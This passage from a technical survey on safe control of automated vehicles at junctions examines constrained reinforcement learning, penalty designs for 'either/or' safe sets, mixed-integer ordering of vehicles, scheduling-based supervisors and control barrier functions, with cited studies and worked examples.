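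Suppose each crash has a cost of 1, the limit is one crash per hundred crossings (d = 0.01), and hurrying gains 2 points at a crash risk of 2%, as in the choice above. Suppose also that λ starts at 0, η is 1,000, and the program finds the best policy for each value of λ. At first the policy always hurries, so J_C is 0.02 and each update raises λ by 10. Once λ passes 100, the policy never hurries. J_C then drops to 0, λ falls by 10, and the policy starts hurrying again. From then on it alternates between always hurrying and never hurrying, although a real program changes the policy more gradually.

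The best policy within the limit hurries in half of all crossings, which produces exactly one crash per hundred crossings. The multiplier replaces a penalty that the designer had to guess, but the policy still allows crashes in order to gain speed.

### What a limit on expected cost permits

A policy that meets this limit exactly has a 63% chance of at least one crash in 100 independent crossings. The limit also applies to the average over all starting states. A policy could meet it by crossing safely from 99% of them and crashing every time from the remaining 1%, even if all of those crashes were avoidable.

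Discounting can loosen the limit further. Many reinforcement-learning programs multiply later rewards and costs by a factor slightly below 1 for each time step. With a factor of 0.95 and steps of 0.1 s, a crash after 4 s counts as only 0.13 of a crash. A limit of 0.01 on the discounted cost would permit such a crash in almost 8% of crossings.

Setting the limit to zero would require every run to have zero cost, since costs are never negative. But the multiplier could then never fall, and it would keep growing as long as any crash occurred. A finite number of runs also cannot show that the limit holds. Even 300 crossings without a crash are statistically compatible with a crash rate of about 1%.

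### Three vehicles at a crossing, 2020

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wen, Duan and colleagues, 2020) applies a limit of this kind to a junction without traffic lights. Three vehicles start at random positions and speeds on fixed tracks, and one policy sets all three accelerations, between −3 and 3 m/s². The reward is 10 for each vehicle that gets through, −1 for each time step and 10 more for completing the task. A collision adds 50 to a separate risk total, whose expected value should stay below 5.

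Alongside the usual policy and value networks, a third network predicts the future risk. Each update looks for the largest gain in reward for which the predicted risk stays within the limit. It also keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the predictions are unreliable for a very different policy. Sometimes no policy within reach meets the limit. Several copies of the simulation therefore run in parallel, and only those with a solvable problem contribute to the policy update. If there are none, the update simply reduces the risk. (The paper prints the test for a solvable problem the wrong way round. Its two conditions describe a policy that is over the limit and too far from it to return in one update.)

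| Method | Return after training | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel constrained method | 0, after about 800 epochs | near the limit of 5 |
| Same constraint, no parallel copies | −5, after about 1,400 epochs | near the limit of 5 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (PPO) | −15 | about 30 |

The constrained methods reduced the risk and earned more reward. But each collision adds 50 to the risk, so an average risk of 5 means about one collision in ten episodes, or more if the risk is discounted. Collisions therefore happened during training, and the limit allowed the finished policy to keep causing them. Wen and colleagues prefer a risk close to the limit because a lower risk would reduce speed. Their claim that the method guarantees safety during learning can only refer to the average risk.

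Some of the collisions may have been unavoidable, because the vehicles never drive slower than 6 m/s and so cannot stop and wait. In a second task, keeping a single car in its lane, no simulated car left the lane during training with the parallel method. That constraint has no "or", because the car must be right of one edge *and* left of the other. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, so comparing them does not show how much difficulty the "or" adds.

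### Charging for the worst moment of a run

Some methods define the cost so that it reflects every state in a run. Zheng and colleagues use the largest violation in the run. Suppose a simulator checks the running example every 0.1 s, neither car brakes, and the violation is 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 m deep at successive checks. These depths add up to 9 m, and checking twice as often would roughly double the total. Zheng and colleagues count only the amount by which each violation exceeds the largest one so far. The amounts are then 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 m, which add up to the largest violation, 3 m.

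The same positions can now lead to different future costs, depending on what happened earlier in the run, so the networks that predict the cost receive the worst violation so far as an extra input during training. Zheng and colleagues do not discount this cost, so a late violation counts as much as an early one.

The multiplier still controls only the average of these worst violations. A limit of 1 cm, for example, allows a 3 m violation in one run out of 300, which a requirement of safety with probability 1 would rule out.

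When several vehicles share a constraint, the program must also determine which of them to penalize. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three robots carrying a load towards an obstacle, where penalizing all three equally leads to a deadlock. They differentiate a smoothed robustness score with respect to each robot's command and divide the penalty in proportion to the size of these derivatives. For the two cars on unchanged courses, this method would give equal shares, so it does not determine which car should yield.

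Compared with other constrained methods, they report 1.6 to 5.1 times as many safe and successful runs when carrying a load, an 11.1% improvement in navigation and 50–68% more traffic throughput. Their requirements all have the form "always this *and* this", so the results do not cover constraints joined by "or". A designer could use c as a single condition that contains the "or". Either way, the multiplier rises only after the measured cost exceeds the limit, so violations during training are part of how the method learns.

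### Flat costs, distance penalties and the wrong disjunct

A cost of 1 when both cars are in the zone, and 0 otherwise, treats all four position conditions alike. Every safe crossing has zero cost, whichever car goes first, so the designer doesn't have to choose a disjunct. But a collision 3 m deep has the same cost as one 10 cm deep, so the cost gives no direction to a program that follows gradients through the motion model.

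Model-free reinforcement learning can still learn from such a cost if it finds runs both with and without a collision to compare. In the running example, finding both could take a long time. Suppose the policy starts by holding both cars' speeds constant, and training adds random accelerations of typically 1 m/s², redrawn separately for each car every 0.1 s. These mostly cancel out, so by 3.5 s they have typically changed the distance between the two cars' positions by only 1.7 m, while a safe crossing needs a change of 6 m. Only about one run in 5,000 would avoid the collision.

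A penalty on the depth of the violation does have a direction, but it measures distance and ignores how hard the cars have to brake. Suppose A is a tractor at its top speed of 5 m/s, 15 m before the zone, and B is a car at 20 m/s, 74 m before it. If neither brakes, the worst moment comes at 3.88 s:

| Order | Depth of violation without braking | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor first | 3.6 m | car brakes at 1.70 m/s² |
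| Car first | 4.4 m | tractor brakes at 0.65 m/s² |

The distance penalty pushes training towards "tractor first" because that condition is closer to being met, even though the other order needs less than half the braking rate. Adding a comfort term to the objective may not correct this, because training would have to pass through a larger violation of the constraint to reach the better order.

### Piecewise-affine penalties for unions of safe sets

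He, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Constrained Piecewise Affine Systems*, design penalties for state constraints of this shape. A polyhedron is a set described by linear inequalities joined by "and", and their safe set is a union of polyhedra, so the state must lie in at least one of them. The penalty is

P = p · min over polyhedra of ( max of 0 and the violations of that polyhedron's inequalities ),

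where p is a weight. For each polyhedron, the inner part finds the worst violation, and the minimum then picks the polyhedron that is easiest to satisfy. A second version adds up the violations within each polyhedron instead of taking the worst.

For the two cars, each of the four position conditions is a polyhedron defined by a single inequality, so both versions reduce to p times the depth of the violation. At 3.5 s without braking, the penalty is 3p. The tractor example therefore also applies to this penalty, at least within a single time step.

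He and colleagues avoid some of this problem by training in a different way. Instead of following the slope of one simulated run, they compute a cost-to-go, which is the lowest total cost from each state onwards, including penalties. The calculation starts from a rough guess and improves it repeatedly:

new cost-to-go(x) = min over commands u of [ cost of x and u + P(x) + old cost-to-go(next state) ].

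A network learns the new values from a sample of states before the next round. Each round compares all permitted commands, so if the network represents the cost-to-go accurately enough, the result can account for a lower-cost order of passage that lies beyond a deeper violation.

The penalty is piecewise affine, meaning that its graph consists of flat pieces. If the motion model is also piecewise affine, and the other costs are sums or maxima of absolute values, the exact cost-to-go after any number of rounds is piecewise affine too. Networks with ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, also produce piecewise affine functions. A solver for problems with 0/1 choices can then find the best command in each round. Logarithmic penalties would destroy this structure and can become infinite.

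He and colleagues add the penalty either to the current state, as above, or to the next one. In the second version, they sample only states from which the cars can stay safe for the number of steps considered so far. This concentrates training where it is useful and gave lower errors in their test. But the "or" means that describing these states takes a lot of computation. Each step combines every polyhedron from the previous step with every polyhedron of the safe set, so for two cars there are up to 4, then 16, then 64. After ten steps the upper limit is about 4 million, although many of these polyhedra would be empty or redundant.

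#### What the guarantees assume

He and colleagues prove that their controllers are stable and safe under several conditions. The system must have a target state where it can rest at zero cost, and from every state that permits a safe solution, some policy must reach that target in a finite number of steps. The network's estimate of the cost-to-go must be within a fixed percentage of the true value throughout the region considered, and a separate policy network may add only a small multiple of the state's own cost. They acknowledge that the accuracy conditions are difficult to verify.

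The guarantee covers only states whose cost-to-go is below a level low enough to exclude every violation. At a junction this appears to rule out the states that matter most, those in which the cars have not yet reached the zone. Suppose the target is for both cars to park beyond the zone. Two cars about to leave the zone together have less road ahead than two cars that have not reached it, and their shallow violation adds only a very small penalty, so their cost-to-go is lower. Any level high enough to include the cars before the zone therefore also includes a violation.

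A second result avoids this problem. After training, the program checks by exact calculation that every run from a chosen set of starting states meets the constraint for N steps and then reaches a smaller region already proven safe. This check could cover a crossing, but its complexity grows exponentially with N. In their example, He and colleagues use N = 3, while a 5 s crossing in steps of 0.1 s would need N = 50.

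#### Results for a pendulum and a line of cars

The example with an "or" is an inverted pendulum between elastic walls. It must stay within either a wide range of angles with a low speed limit *or* a narrow range with a higher one, so it may move faster when it is nearly upright. The simulated runs satisfied this constraint. However, the two ranges overlap around the target, which makes the choice much easier than avoiding a collision by passing on one side or the other. In the version without the "or", one run exceeded its limits by about 5%, and retraining with constraints tightened by 10% removed the violation.

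In the vehicle example, three cars follow a leader and must keep gaps between 10 and 30 m, with no constraints joined by "or". The policy network was trained on sampled states and a motion model, so no vehicle had to drive unsafely during training. The trained network met every constraint in 99 of 100 runs. A conventional controller that plans ahead at each step did so in all 100, but took about 200 times as long to compute a command.

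### Two cars at an uncontrolled junction

*Value Approximation for Two-Player General-Sum Differential Games with State Constraints* (Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues, 2023) compares a fixed penalty with a constraint that holds in every state. The comparison uses two cars at a junction where neither has priority. Each car minimises its own squared acceleration and should be back at 18 m/s after 3 s. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither car can reduce its cost by changing only its own commands.

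With a hard constraint, the cost-to-go is infinite wherever a collision is unavoidable. It jumps at the edge of that region, and neural networks learn such jumps poorly. The penalty version replaces the infinite cost with 10,000 and smooths the edges of the collision zone.

The other version uses the epigraph technique, which adds a budget z for the cost a car may still incur. The budget shrinks as the car brakes or accelerates. The network learns

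V = max( worst future violation, final cost − remaining budget ),

which is zero or less if the car can stay safe *and* stay within its budget. Unlike the original cost-to-go, V has no jump. The smallest budget for which V is at most zero is the true cost. In the running example, B's braking costs 1.3 units, so a budget of 2 is enough. With A at −6 m and B at −8 m, no budget is, because the collision is unavoidable.

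Zhang and colleagues trained networks in five ways. Three used only randomly chosen states and checked whether the network satisfied the cost-to-go equation at those states. The first used the full penalty from the start, the second made it steeper in 50 stages, and the third used the epigraph version. The fourth method learned from solved trajectories, and the fifth combined these with random states and the penalty. In tests, the networks controlled both cars from starting states where the reference solution avoided a collision. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison for two cars meeting on a narrow road and for two changing lanes.

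| Training method | Collisions, junction | Narrow road | Lane change | Computing time, junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full penalty, random states | 84.8% | 81.3% | 30.2% | 195 min |
| Penalty made gradually steeper | 0.67% | 95.2% | 23.0% | 195 min |
| Epigraph, random states | 42.3% | 48.3% | 46.2% | 600 min |
| Solved trajectories | 1.67% | 2.17% | 0.33% | 194 min |
| Solved trajectories and penalty | 0% | 1.67% | 0% | 193 min |

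The full penalty fails because the equation describes how the cost-to-go changes from one state to the next. Random states almost never fall exactly where the cost-to-go jumps, so a network without the jump can satisfy the equation at every sampled state. Making the penalty steeper in stages helps at the junction but fails, at least with the same computing time, on the narrow road, where the cars also steer and the state has more variables.

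The epigraph network identified the unsafe starting states well but controlled the cars badly, because a controller derives its commands from the slope of the network's output, and that slope was inaccurate. When Zhang and colleagues added correct slopes from solved trajectories to the training data, the network became about as safe as the best method. The table therefore mostly shows the value of solved examples and is weak evidence against the epigraph technique.

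Lower error also did not mean fewer collisions in a test with one cautious car, which treats a longer stretch of road as the conflict zone. The gradually steeper penalty had a collision rate of 0.5%, against 3.5% for the combined method, although its average error in the cost-to-go was eight times as large. Replacing the smooth tanh units with ReLU units raised the combined method's collision rate at the junction from 0 to 19.8%, which is a problem for anyone who wants the exact piecewise-affine structure that He and colleagues rely on.

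This kind of training evaluates sampled states instead of driving a car. About 20% of those states lead to a collision, but all the collisions in the table come from testing the finished networks.

### Learning the order of passage as a classification

If a controller needs the slope of the cost-to-go, a network can learn it directly. *Learning Nash Equilibrial Hamiltonian for Two-Player Collision-Avoiding Interactions* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2025) trains networks to predict the co-states, which are the rates at which the cost-to-go changes with each car's position and speed. For cars controlled by acceleration, the co-state for position is constant except for two jumps, when the car enters and leaves the collision region. Its final value and the times and size of the jumps therefore describe it for the whole crossing.

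The size of the jump, q, depends on which car yields. For one car, q takes roughly one value when the car is ahead and should accelerate, another when it is behind and should brake, and a third when the other car is too far away to matter. The cost-to-go varies steeply between these cases, while q is almost constant within each. Zhang and colleagues describe learning q as close to a classification problem. This resembles a policy that first picks the order in which the cars go and then a braking rate.

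Zhang and colleagues trained each kind of network 20 times for each of several amounts of data and tested the networks on 575 starting states from which the reference solution was free of collisions. Networks that predicted co-states caused fewer collisions than networks that predicted the cost-to-go. The average co-state errors did not differ significantly between the two kinds, but those of the cost-to-go networks varied more from one training run to the next. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this variation causes the extra collisions. Choosing new training examples where the predictions contradicted the theory helped significantly only with 250 examples, an intermediate amount of data.

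The network learns to resolve the "or" by reproducing choices already made in its training data. A crossing can have one equilibrium in which car A yields and another in which car B does. When preparing the data, Zhang and colleagues start the solver from several initial guesses and keep the solution with the best combined result for both cars, so the order is already chosen in every example. If the network misclassifies a state where the two orders are nearly tied, both cars get the wrong commands.

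## Deciding who goes first: integer variables and learned orderings

Working out how hard each car should brake is comparatively easy once we know which car goes first. An optimisation program can represent the order with a variable that is either 0 or 1. A solver can search for the best value, or a trained network can predict it.

### Switching an inequality on and off

Let k be 1 if A goes first and 0 if B does. The requirement "B enters after A leaves, or A enters after B leaves" becomes two inequalities that must both hold:

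exit_A ≤ entry_B + M(1 − k)

exit_B ≤ entry_A + M·k

M is a large constant, here 10 s. When k = 1, A must leave before B enters, and the lower inequality has 10 s of slack, so it doesn't restrict anything. When k = 0, B must leave before A enters, and the upper inequality has the slack instead. Such inequalities are called big-M constraints.

If neither car brakes in the running example, A is in the zone from 3.0 to 3.8 s and B from 3.2 to 4.0 s. Setting k = 1 requires 3.8 ≤ 3.2, and k = 0 requires 4.0 ≤ 3.0. Both inequalities are false, so the program correctly rejects the schedule.

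Solvers try to avoid testing every combination of 0s and 1s. In a method called branch and bound, the solver first lets k take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier. If this relaxed problem has no solution, or none better than a plan already found, the solver discards every combination the relaxed problem covers. Otherwise it fixes one variable at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the test for each.

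With k = ½, the two inequalities become 3.8 ≤ 8.2 and 4.0 ≤ 8.0. Both hold, so the collision is feasible in the relaxed problem, and the relaxation gives the solver no information about which vehicle should go first.

A smaller M does not fix this. Adding the two inequalities cancels k and leaves only the condition that the two cars' times in the zone add up to at most M. In the colliding schedule they add up to 1.6 s, so excluding it requires M below 1.6 s. But any M below 1.97 s would also forbid the safe plan in which B gives way with the least possible braking, because B then leaves the zone 1.97 s after A enters.

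A very large M causes a different problem, because solvers accept values of k within a small tolerance of 0 or 1. With a tolerance of 0.00001 and M = 100,000 s, a k slightly below 1 can give the upper inequality 1 s of slack, which is enough to allow the 0.6 s overlap.

### The convex-hull formulation

A tighter relaxed problem uses the convex hull of the safe schedules, the smallest convex set containing them. Suppose for simplicity that the speed limit is 10 m/s and that any delay happens before the zone, which each car then crosses in 0.8 s. The earliest entry times are 3.0 s for A and 3.2 s for B. If A goes first, B can enter from 3.8 s, and if B goes first, A can enter from 4.0 s.

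The convex hull contains these schedules and all mixtures of them. No mixture has A entering at 3.0 s and B at 3.2 s, so the relaxed problem now excludes the schedule in which neither car gives way. If the program minimises the sum of the two entry times, the big-M version gives 6.2 s, as if neither car had to wait, while the convex-hull version gives the true minimum of 6.8 s.

This version still accepts the schedule halfway between the two orders, in which both cars enter at 3.5 s, so here too the solver must finish with k at exactly 0 or 1.

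To write the convex hull as inequalities, the program splits each entry time into two parts, one for each order. The "A first" parts must satisfy the "A first" constraints with every constant multiplied by k:

T_B1 ≥ T_A1 + 0.8k, with T_A1 between 3.0k and 10k and T_B1 between 3.2k and 10k.

The 10 s deadline is the upper limit. The "B first" parts satisfy the constraints for B going first, with every constant multiplied by 1 − k. If k = 1, these parts are all zero and the other parts are the actual schedule.

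The number of variables is a larger problem. With 8 vehicles and one zone, there are 28 pairs, and splitting both entry times in each pair into two parts adds 112 variables. Even then, the relaxed problem is exact only for each pair separately. The convex hull for all 8 vehicles together would need a copy of every entry time for every possible order, which is over 320,000 variables. The big-M version needs only the 8 entry times and one 0/1 variable per pair, and the mixed-integer studies of vehicles described below use it.

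### How the number of orders grows

| Vehicles sharing one zone | Pairs, each with a 0/1 variable | Settings of these variables | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 |
| 8 | 28 | about 268 million | 40,320 |
| 20 | 190 | about 10⁵⁷ | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

Most settings are contradictory, such as "A before B, B before C, C before A". Queues rule out more orders, because a car can't overtake the one in front. If the 8 vehicles wait in two lanes of four, only 70 orders remain.

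Many controllers avoid the search. According to *Optimization-based Coordination of Traffic Lights and Automated Vehicles at Intersections* (2025), some earlier work fixes the order with a rule such as first come, first served and optimises only the motion, while a few studies optimise both. A fixed rule is fast but can produce a poor order. In the earlier example, the tractor would reach the zone at 3.0 s and the faster car at 3.7 s. First come, first served therefore makes the car brake at 1.70 m/s², although the tractor could have given way by braking at 0.65 m/s².

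### Junction safety as job-shop scheduling

Job-shop scheduling in factories involves a similar choice of order. Each job has to visit certain machines in a given sequence, and each machine handles one job at a time. Ahn and Del Vecchio treat vehicles as jobs, conflict zones as machines, and a vehicle's passage through a zone as an operation. The unknown is the time T at which each operation starts.

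They represent the problem as a graph whose nodes are the operations. A conjunctive arc links two operations of the same vehicle and has a fixed direction, because the vehicle reaches its zones in a known sequence. A disjunctive arc links operations of two vehicles that use the same zone, and choosing its direction decides which vehicle goes first. Each disjunctive arc has a pair of big-M constraints.

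Three times describe what a vehicle can do:

- The **release time** is the earliest time at which it can enter the zone.
- The **deadline** is the latest time at which it can enter, under full braking.
- The **process time** is the earliest time at which it can leave, given when it enters. In a factory this would be a duration, but here it is a time on the clock.

A vehicle's lateness is how long after its deadline it enters a zone. The program finds the schedule with the smallest maximum lateness.

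When A is at −6 m and B is at −8 m, the latenesses are the shortfalls calculated earlier, 0.14 s if A goes first and 0.67 s if B does. The smallest possible lateness is therefore 0.14 s, so no safe command exists. With B at −9 m, the smallest possible lateness is zero.

Ahn and Del Vecchio prove that a safe command exists if and only if there is a schedule with zero lateness. In such a schedule, each entry time lies between the times that full throttle and full braking would produce. Since a vehicle's position changes continuously with the command, some permitted command makes the vehicle enter at exactly the scheduled time. The order constraints keep every zone to one vehicle at a time. Conversely, any safe command produces entry and exit times that satisfy all the constraints.

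The translation replaces a search over commands, which are functions of time, with a search over a list of numbers. A program that chooses a command at every time step needs at least one variable for each vehicle at each step, as Ahn and Del Vecchio point out in their earlier paper. For 8 vehicles and 50 steps, that is at least 400 variables, compared with 8 entry times for one zone.

The equivalence requires a minimum speed above zero. A car that can stop before the zone has no deadline, so its lateness is always zero. Ahn and Del Vecchio assume a positive minimum speed to exclude the trivial solution in which vehicles stop and never cross.

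### Two linear problems that bound the answer

The scheduling problem is hard to solve exactly because a vehicle's exit time depends on its entry speed, which depends on how it approached, and these relations are not linear. Ahn and Del Vecchio therefore solve two simpler problems, both mixed-integer linear programs, which have linear constraints and 0/1 variables.

The optimistic problem allows vehicles to change speed instantly from their first zone onwards, within their speed limits. This gives them more freedom than they have, so if its lateness is positive, no safe command exists. The cautious problem gives them less freedom than they have by assuming full throttle from the first zone onwards. It also assumes the worst entry speed, calculating exits from the minimum speed and arrivals at later zones from the maximum. If its lateness is zero, a safe command exists.

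| Lateness, optimistic problem | Lateness, cautious problem | Safe command |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Exists |
| Zero | Positive | Undecided |
| Positive | Positive | Does not exist |

In the undecided case, the vehicles can avoid meeting in a shrunk version of each zone but not in an inflated one. If speeds in the running example had to stay between 5 and 10 m/s, the 8 m zone would shrink to 4 m and inflate to 12.7 m. With speeds between 8 and 10 m/s, it would shrink to 6.4 m and inflate to 9.0 m. The method is therefore most precise when vehicles cross at similar speeds.

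The supervisor overrides the drivers whenever the cautious problem has positive lateness. In the undecided case, it may therefore intervene while the drivers could still avoid a collision themselves, which is stricter than the capture set requires. At each step it also stores a command from the last schedule that passed the test. If the drivers' next commands fail the test, the stored command is still safe, because the old schedule remains valid with 0.1 s subtracted from every time.

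Ahn and Del Vecchio simulated the large junction with 48 zones and 20 vehicles, which gives 120 operations. Every vehicle started at 5 m/s with its driver at full throttle. The supervisor prevented all collisions and needed at most 0.05 s per step on an ordinary computer, half the 0.1 s available. The program was fast partly because it only checked whether a schedule without lateness existed and didn't have to prove a schedule optimal.

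This is a strong result for a problem with so many possible orders, but it comes from a single starting condition with one vehicle per lane. Job-shop scheduling is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly, so solving for other traffic conditions could take longer than 0.05 s.

### A learned order with computed braking

A policy can choose the order and leave the braking to an optimiser. In *Learning When to Drive in Intersections*, Tram, Batkovic and colleagues (2019) used Q-learning to train a network that estimates the total future reward of each available action. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate. The actions are to "take way" and cross before everyone else, "give way" and wait, or follow one of up to four other vehicles.

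Model predictive control (MPC) then computes the motion. At every step, an optimiser plans about the next 3.3 s, and the car carries out only the start of the plan. The chosen action removes the "or" from the constraints. If B gives way in the running example, its position must be at most 0 from 3.0 to 3.8 s, which is just an upper limit. The remaining problem has linear constraints and a quadratic cost for speed error, acceleration and jerk, so a solver can handle it quickly.

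If the chosen order is physically impossible, the optimiser finds no solution and the policy receives a penalty. The network can therefore learn that an order was a bad choice before a collision happens.

The other simulated drivers did not cooperate. Each had a random intention: to keep going, to stop for crossing traffic, or to slow down without stopping. Tram and colleagues compared MPC with a simpler controller that follows one target vehicle at a time.

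| Controller | Success, one crossing point | Success, two crossing points | Training episodes, one crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 97.3% | 95.2% | about 10,000 |
| Simpler controller | 96.1% | 90.9% | about 40,000 |

The advantage is clearest with two crossing points, where the car has to consider several vehicles at once. A failure can be a collision or a timeout. The paper's collision-to-timeout ratio can be read two ways, but under either reading the MPC version collided in roughly 1% of runs with one crossing point and 2–4% with two, which is far too many for a road vehicle. Tram and colleagues suggest adding a separate collision-avoidance system that may brake harder, so that most failures would become interventions instead of crashes.

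The reward may explain part of the collision rate. It gives 1 point for a success, −1 for a collision, and 0.5 for a timeout. Ignoring comfort and discounting, crossing with collision probability p has an expected reward of 1 − 2p, so the policy gets a higher expected reward by crossing than by waiting for the timeout whenever p is below 25%. The optimiser's constraints also relied on predictions that every other vehicle would hold its speed, but many of the simulated drivers changed theirs.

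An order alone is not enough if vehicles can reverse. In *Multi-vehicle Conflict Resolution in Highly Constrained Spaces*, Shen and Borrelli (2022) consider four cars that block each other in a 30 × 20 m car park. They divide the car park into 2.5 × 2.5 m squares and use reinforcement learning to train a shared policy that moves the cars from square to square. An optimal-control program then computes the real motion, with the extra constraint that each car's front and rear axles are in the chosen squares at the chosen times.

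In the learned solution, one car pulls forward into a parking space and another backs up so that the other two can pass. The optimiser turned this into smooth motion that respects the cars' size and steering limits. It needed a series of starting guesses, beginning with a simple curve for each car, then a drivable path, then a path clear of obstacles, and finally a joint plan. The paper demonstrates the method in detail on this one scene and gives no success rate or computing time, so it is good evidence that the combination can work, but not that it works reliably.

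### Networks that imitate the solver

A network can also learn from problems that a solver has already solved, rather than from rewards, and then predict the 0/1 variables for new traffic. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does this for a car on a multi-lane road. At every planned moment, the car must be ahead of each other vehicle, behind it, to its left or to its right, and big-M constraints switch on one of these four conditions. With three other vehicles, each moment has 14 0/1 variables, four for each vehicle and two for lane changes.

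One method uses a graph neural network, which represents objects as nodes and the relations between them as links. The network fixes the variables it predicts with high confidence and leaves the others to branch and bound. In simulations, it fixed 76.3% of the decisions and made solving 2.5 times faster on average, with negligible loss in plan quality.

The speed-up is modest because the solver still handles the uncertain decisions, which are probably the hardest. This is sensible when two cars are nearly tied, since a guess is most likely to be wrong there. But the solver cannot correct a wrong prediction made with confidence, because that variable is already fixed. If the reduced problem has no solution, a controller can release the fixed variables and solve the full problem, but it then loses the time it saved.

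In *Learning to Solve Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programming with Neural Networks* (Le and Mangharam, 2026), the network generates several candidates, each of which sets all the integer variables and includes a starting guess for the continuous ones. The program keeps the integers fixed and improves the continuous variables in a set number of steps. Each step solves a simplified problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints. Training also tunes these steps to reduce the cost and the constraint violations.

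For the two cars, the candidates could be "A first" and "B first", and the controller would keep the better plan. The computing time is predictable, which is valuable in a moving vehicle. But the fixed number of steps can run out before a plan meets its constraints, so the controller still has to check the result. Le and Mangharam demonstrated the method on a robot pushing a box, not on vehicles.

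#### Predicting times and repairing them

Le and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Accelerating Time-Optimal Trajectory Planning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, avoid 0/1 variables. A central coordinator plans for the vehicles at a junction one after another, starting with those that can leave soonest. Each vehicle's exit time determines its whole motion, so the planner only needs to find the earliest exit time that causes no conflict with the vehicles already planned. The original method starts from the earliest exit time physically possible for the vehicle and increases it in small steps until all the constraints hold.

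In the new version, a graph neural network predicts the exit time, and the search starts from there:

1. If the predicted time is feasible, the program tries earlier times until one fails, and keeps the last that worked.
2. If it is infeasible, the program tries later times until one works.
3. If none works, the program returns the motion for the latest time allowed.

Le and Malikopoulos report that this substantially reduces computing time while preserving the performance of the original planner. The repair is simple but has two weaknesses. Suppose a vehicle could cross either before or after another one, and the network predicts a time after it. The backward search stops as soon as it reaches times that conflict with the other vehicle, so it never finds the earlier gap. The network's predicted time therefore also determines the order in which the vehicles cross. The second weakness is more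 serious, because the last step returns a motion that has failed the safety check. A controller would need a safe command to use instead.

Ahn and Del Vecchio's stored command could serve as the fallback. If a network's proposed schedule passes the check, the vehicles use it. Otherwise, they continue with the last schedule that passed. A bad prediction then delays the vehicles without making them unsafe, provided that every vehicle follows the schedule.

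### When the other driver does not cooperate

That proviso is the main objection to planning an order. Suppose a controller drives only A, and its plan is for A to go first while B gives way by braking at 0.83 m/s². If B's driver does not brake, the plan leads to a collision.

The usual reply is that the controller replans many times a second. In this example, A can start braking as late as 2.0 s and still stop before the zone. By then, B would be 1.7 m further back and 1.7 m/s slower if it were giving way than if it were not, which sensors should be able to detect. If B has not slowed down, the controller can switch to "B first" and stop A.

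After 2.0 s, replanning no longer helps. If B holds its speed and A accelerates as hard as it can, A leaves the zone at 3.56 s, but B enters at 3.20 s. Even if B brakes as expected until 2.0 s and then accelerates at 2 m/s², it enters at 3.40 s, which is still too early. Replanning therefore works only while A has a fallback, such as stopping. After that, A's safety depends on an assumption about B's driver, as in RSS.

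Independent replanning by both cars can also cause trouble. When each sees the other hesitate, both may decide to go or both to wait. Central coordination avoids this, but only among vehicles that take part.

A controller can also plan for different reactions from other drivers. Zhu and colleagues assume that each driver is either cautious, opening a gap for a merging car, or aggressive, closing it. The controller estimates the probability of each type from the driver's past accelerations. It then plans a tree of possible futures, with separate decisions in each branch, so the car can go ahead of a driver who makes room and stay behind one who doesn't. The car may also move towards a gap partly to find out how the other driver reacts. This is more flexible than committing to a single order, but it relies on real drivers behaving roughly like one of the two types.

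*Robust Supervisors for Intersection Collision Avoidance in the Presence of Uncontrolled Vehicles* takes a more cautious approach, reserving the junction for the whole period in which an uncontrolled vehicle could be inside and scheduling the controlled vehicles around that period. Suppose A is uncontrolled and may hold any speed between 8 and 10 m/s. It could be in the zone at any time from 3.0 to 4.75 s. B cannot leave the zone before 3.0 s, so it has to wait until 4.75 s to enter, braking at 1.37 m/s² instead of 0.83 m/s². The guarantee now depends only on A staying within the assumed speed range, and no longer on A's driver giving way.

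## Barrier functions for safe sets joined by "or"

Planning an order of passage fixes a whole crossing in advance, whereas a barrier function restricts only the next command. A small program can therefore use one to correct any policy's output many times a second. A single safe set requires one inequality. When several safe sets are joined by "or", the program must also handle states where two of their barrier functions have equal values.

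### From a safe set to a limit on the command

A control barrier function h is zero or more in the safe states and negative elsewhere. Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, require that every state allows a command for which

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh. The margin h may then shrink by at most a fraction γ of itself per second, so it can approach zero but never cross it.

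Suppose the policy sets B's speed directly, and let h = −p_B, which is B's distance to the zone. This distance shrinks at B's speed, so with γ = 1 per second, B may drive at up to 10 m/s when it is 10 m away and up to 1 m/s when it is 1 m away, and it never enters the zone.

A safety filter applies this limit to a policy. At every step, it looks for the command u that is closest to the policy's command u₀ and satisfies the inequality:

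minimise |u − u₀|² subject to: rate of change of h under u ≥ −α(h).

If the command enters the equations of motion linearly, as acceleration does here, this is a quadratic program, which has a quadratic cost and linear constraints. The rate of change of h then has the form a + b·u, and the solution is

u = u₀ + max(0, −α(h) − a − b·u₀) · b / |b|².

When the policy's command already satisfies the inequality, the maximum is zero and the filter leaves the command unchanged. Otherwise, the filter adds the smallest correction that makes the command satisfy the inequality.

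This formula does not include the limits on braking and acceleration. Once a designer adds them to the program, there may be no command that satisfies all the constraints, so the filter cannot output a safe one.

### Why a limit on position is not enough

B's policy actually sets its acceleration. The distance to the zone still shrinks at B's speed, but no command can change that speed instantly, so b is zero and the inequality doesn't restrict the command. The relative degree of h is the number of times one has to differentiate h before the command appears, which is 2 for a position controlled through acceleration.

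One remedy is to include the stopping distance in the function:

h = −p_B − v_B²/10.

This is how far before the zone B would stop under full braking, and we can call it B's stopping margin. Its rate of change is −v_B(1 + u/5), so the inequality becomes

u ≤ 5(γh/v_B − 1).

With γ = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the filter starts to brake B 20 m before the zone. At 12 m, the stopping margin is 2 m and B must brake at 4 m/s². The limit never goes below −5 m/s² while h is zero or more, so the brakes can always deliver what the filter requires.

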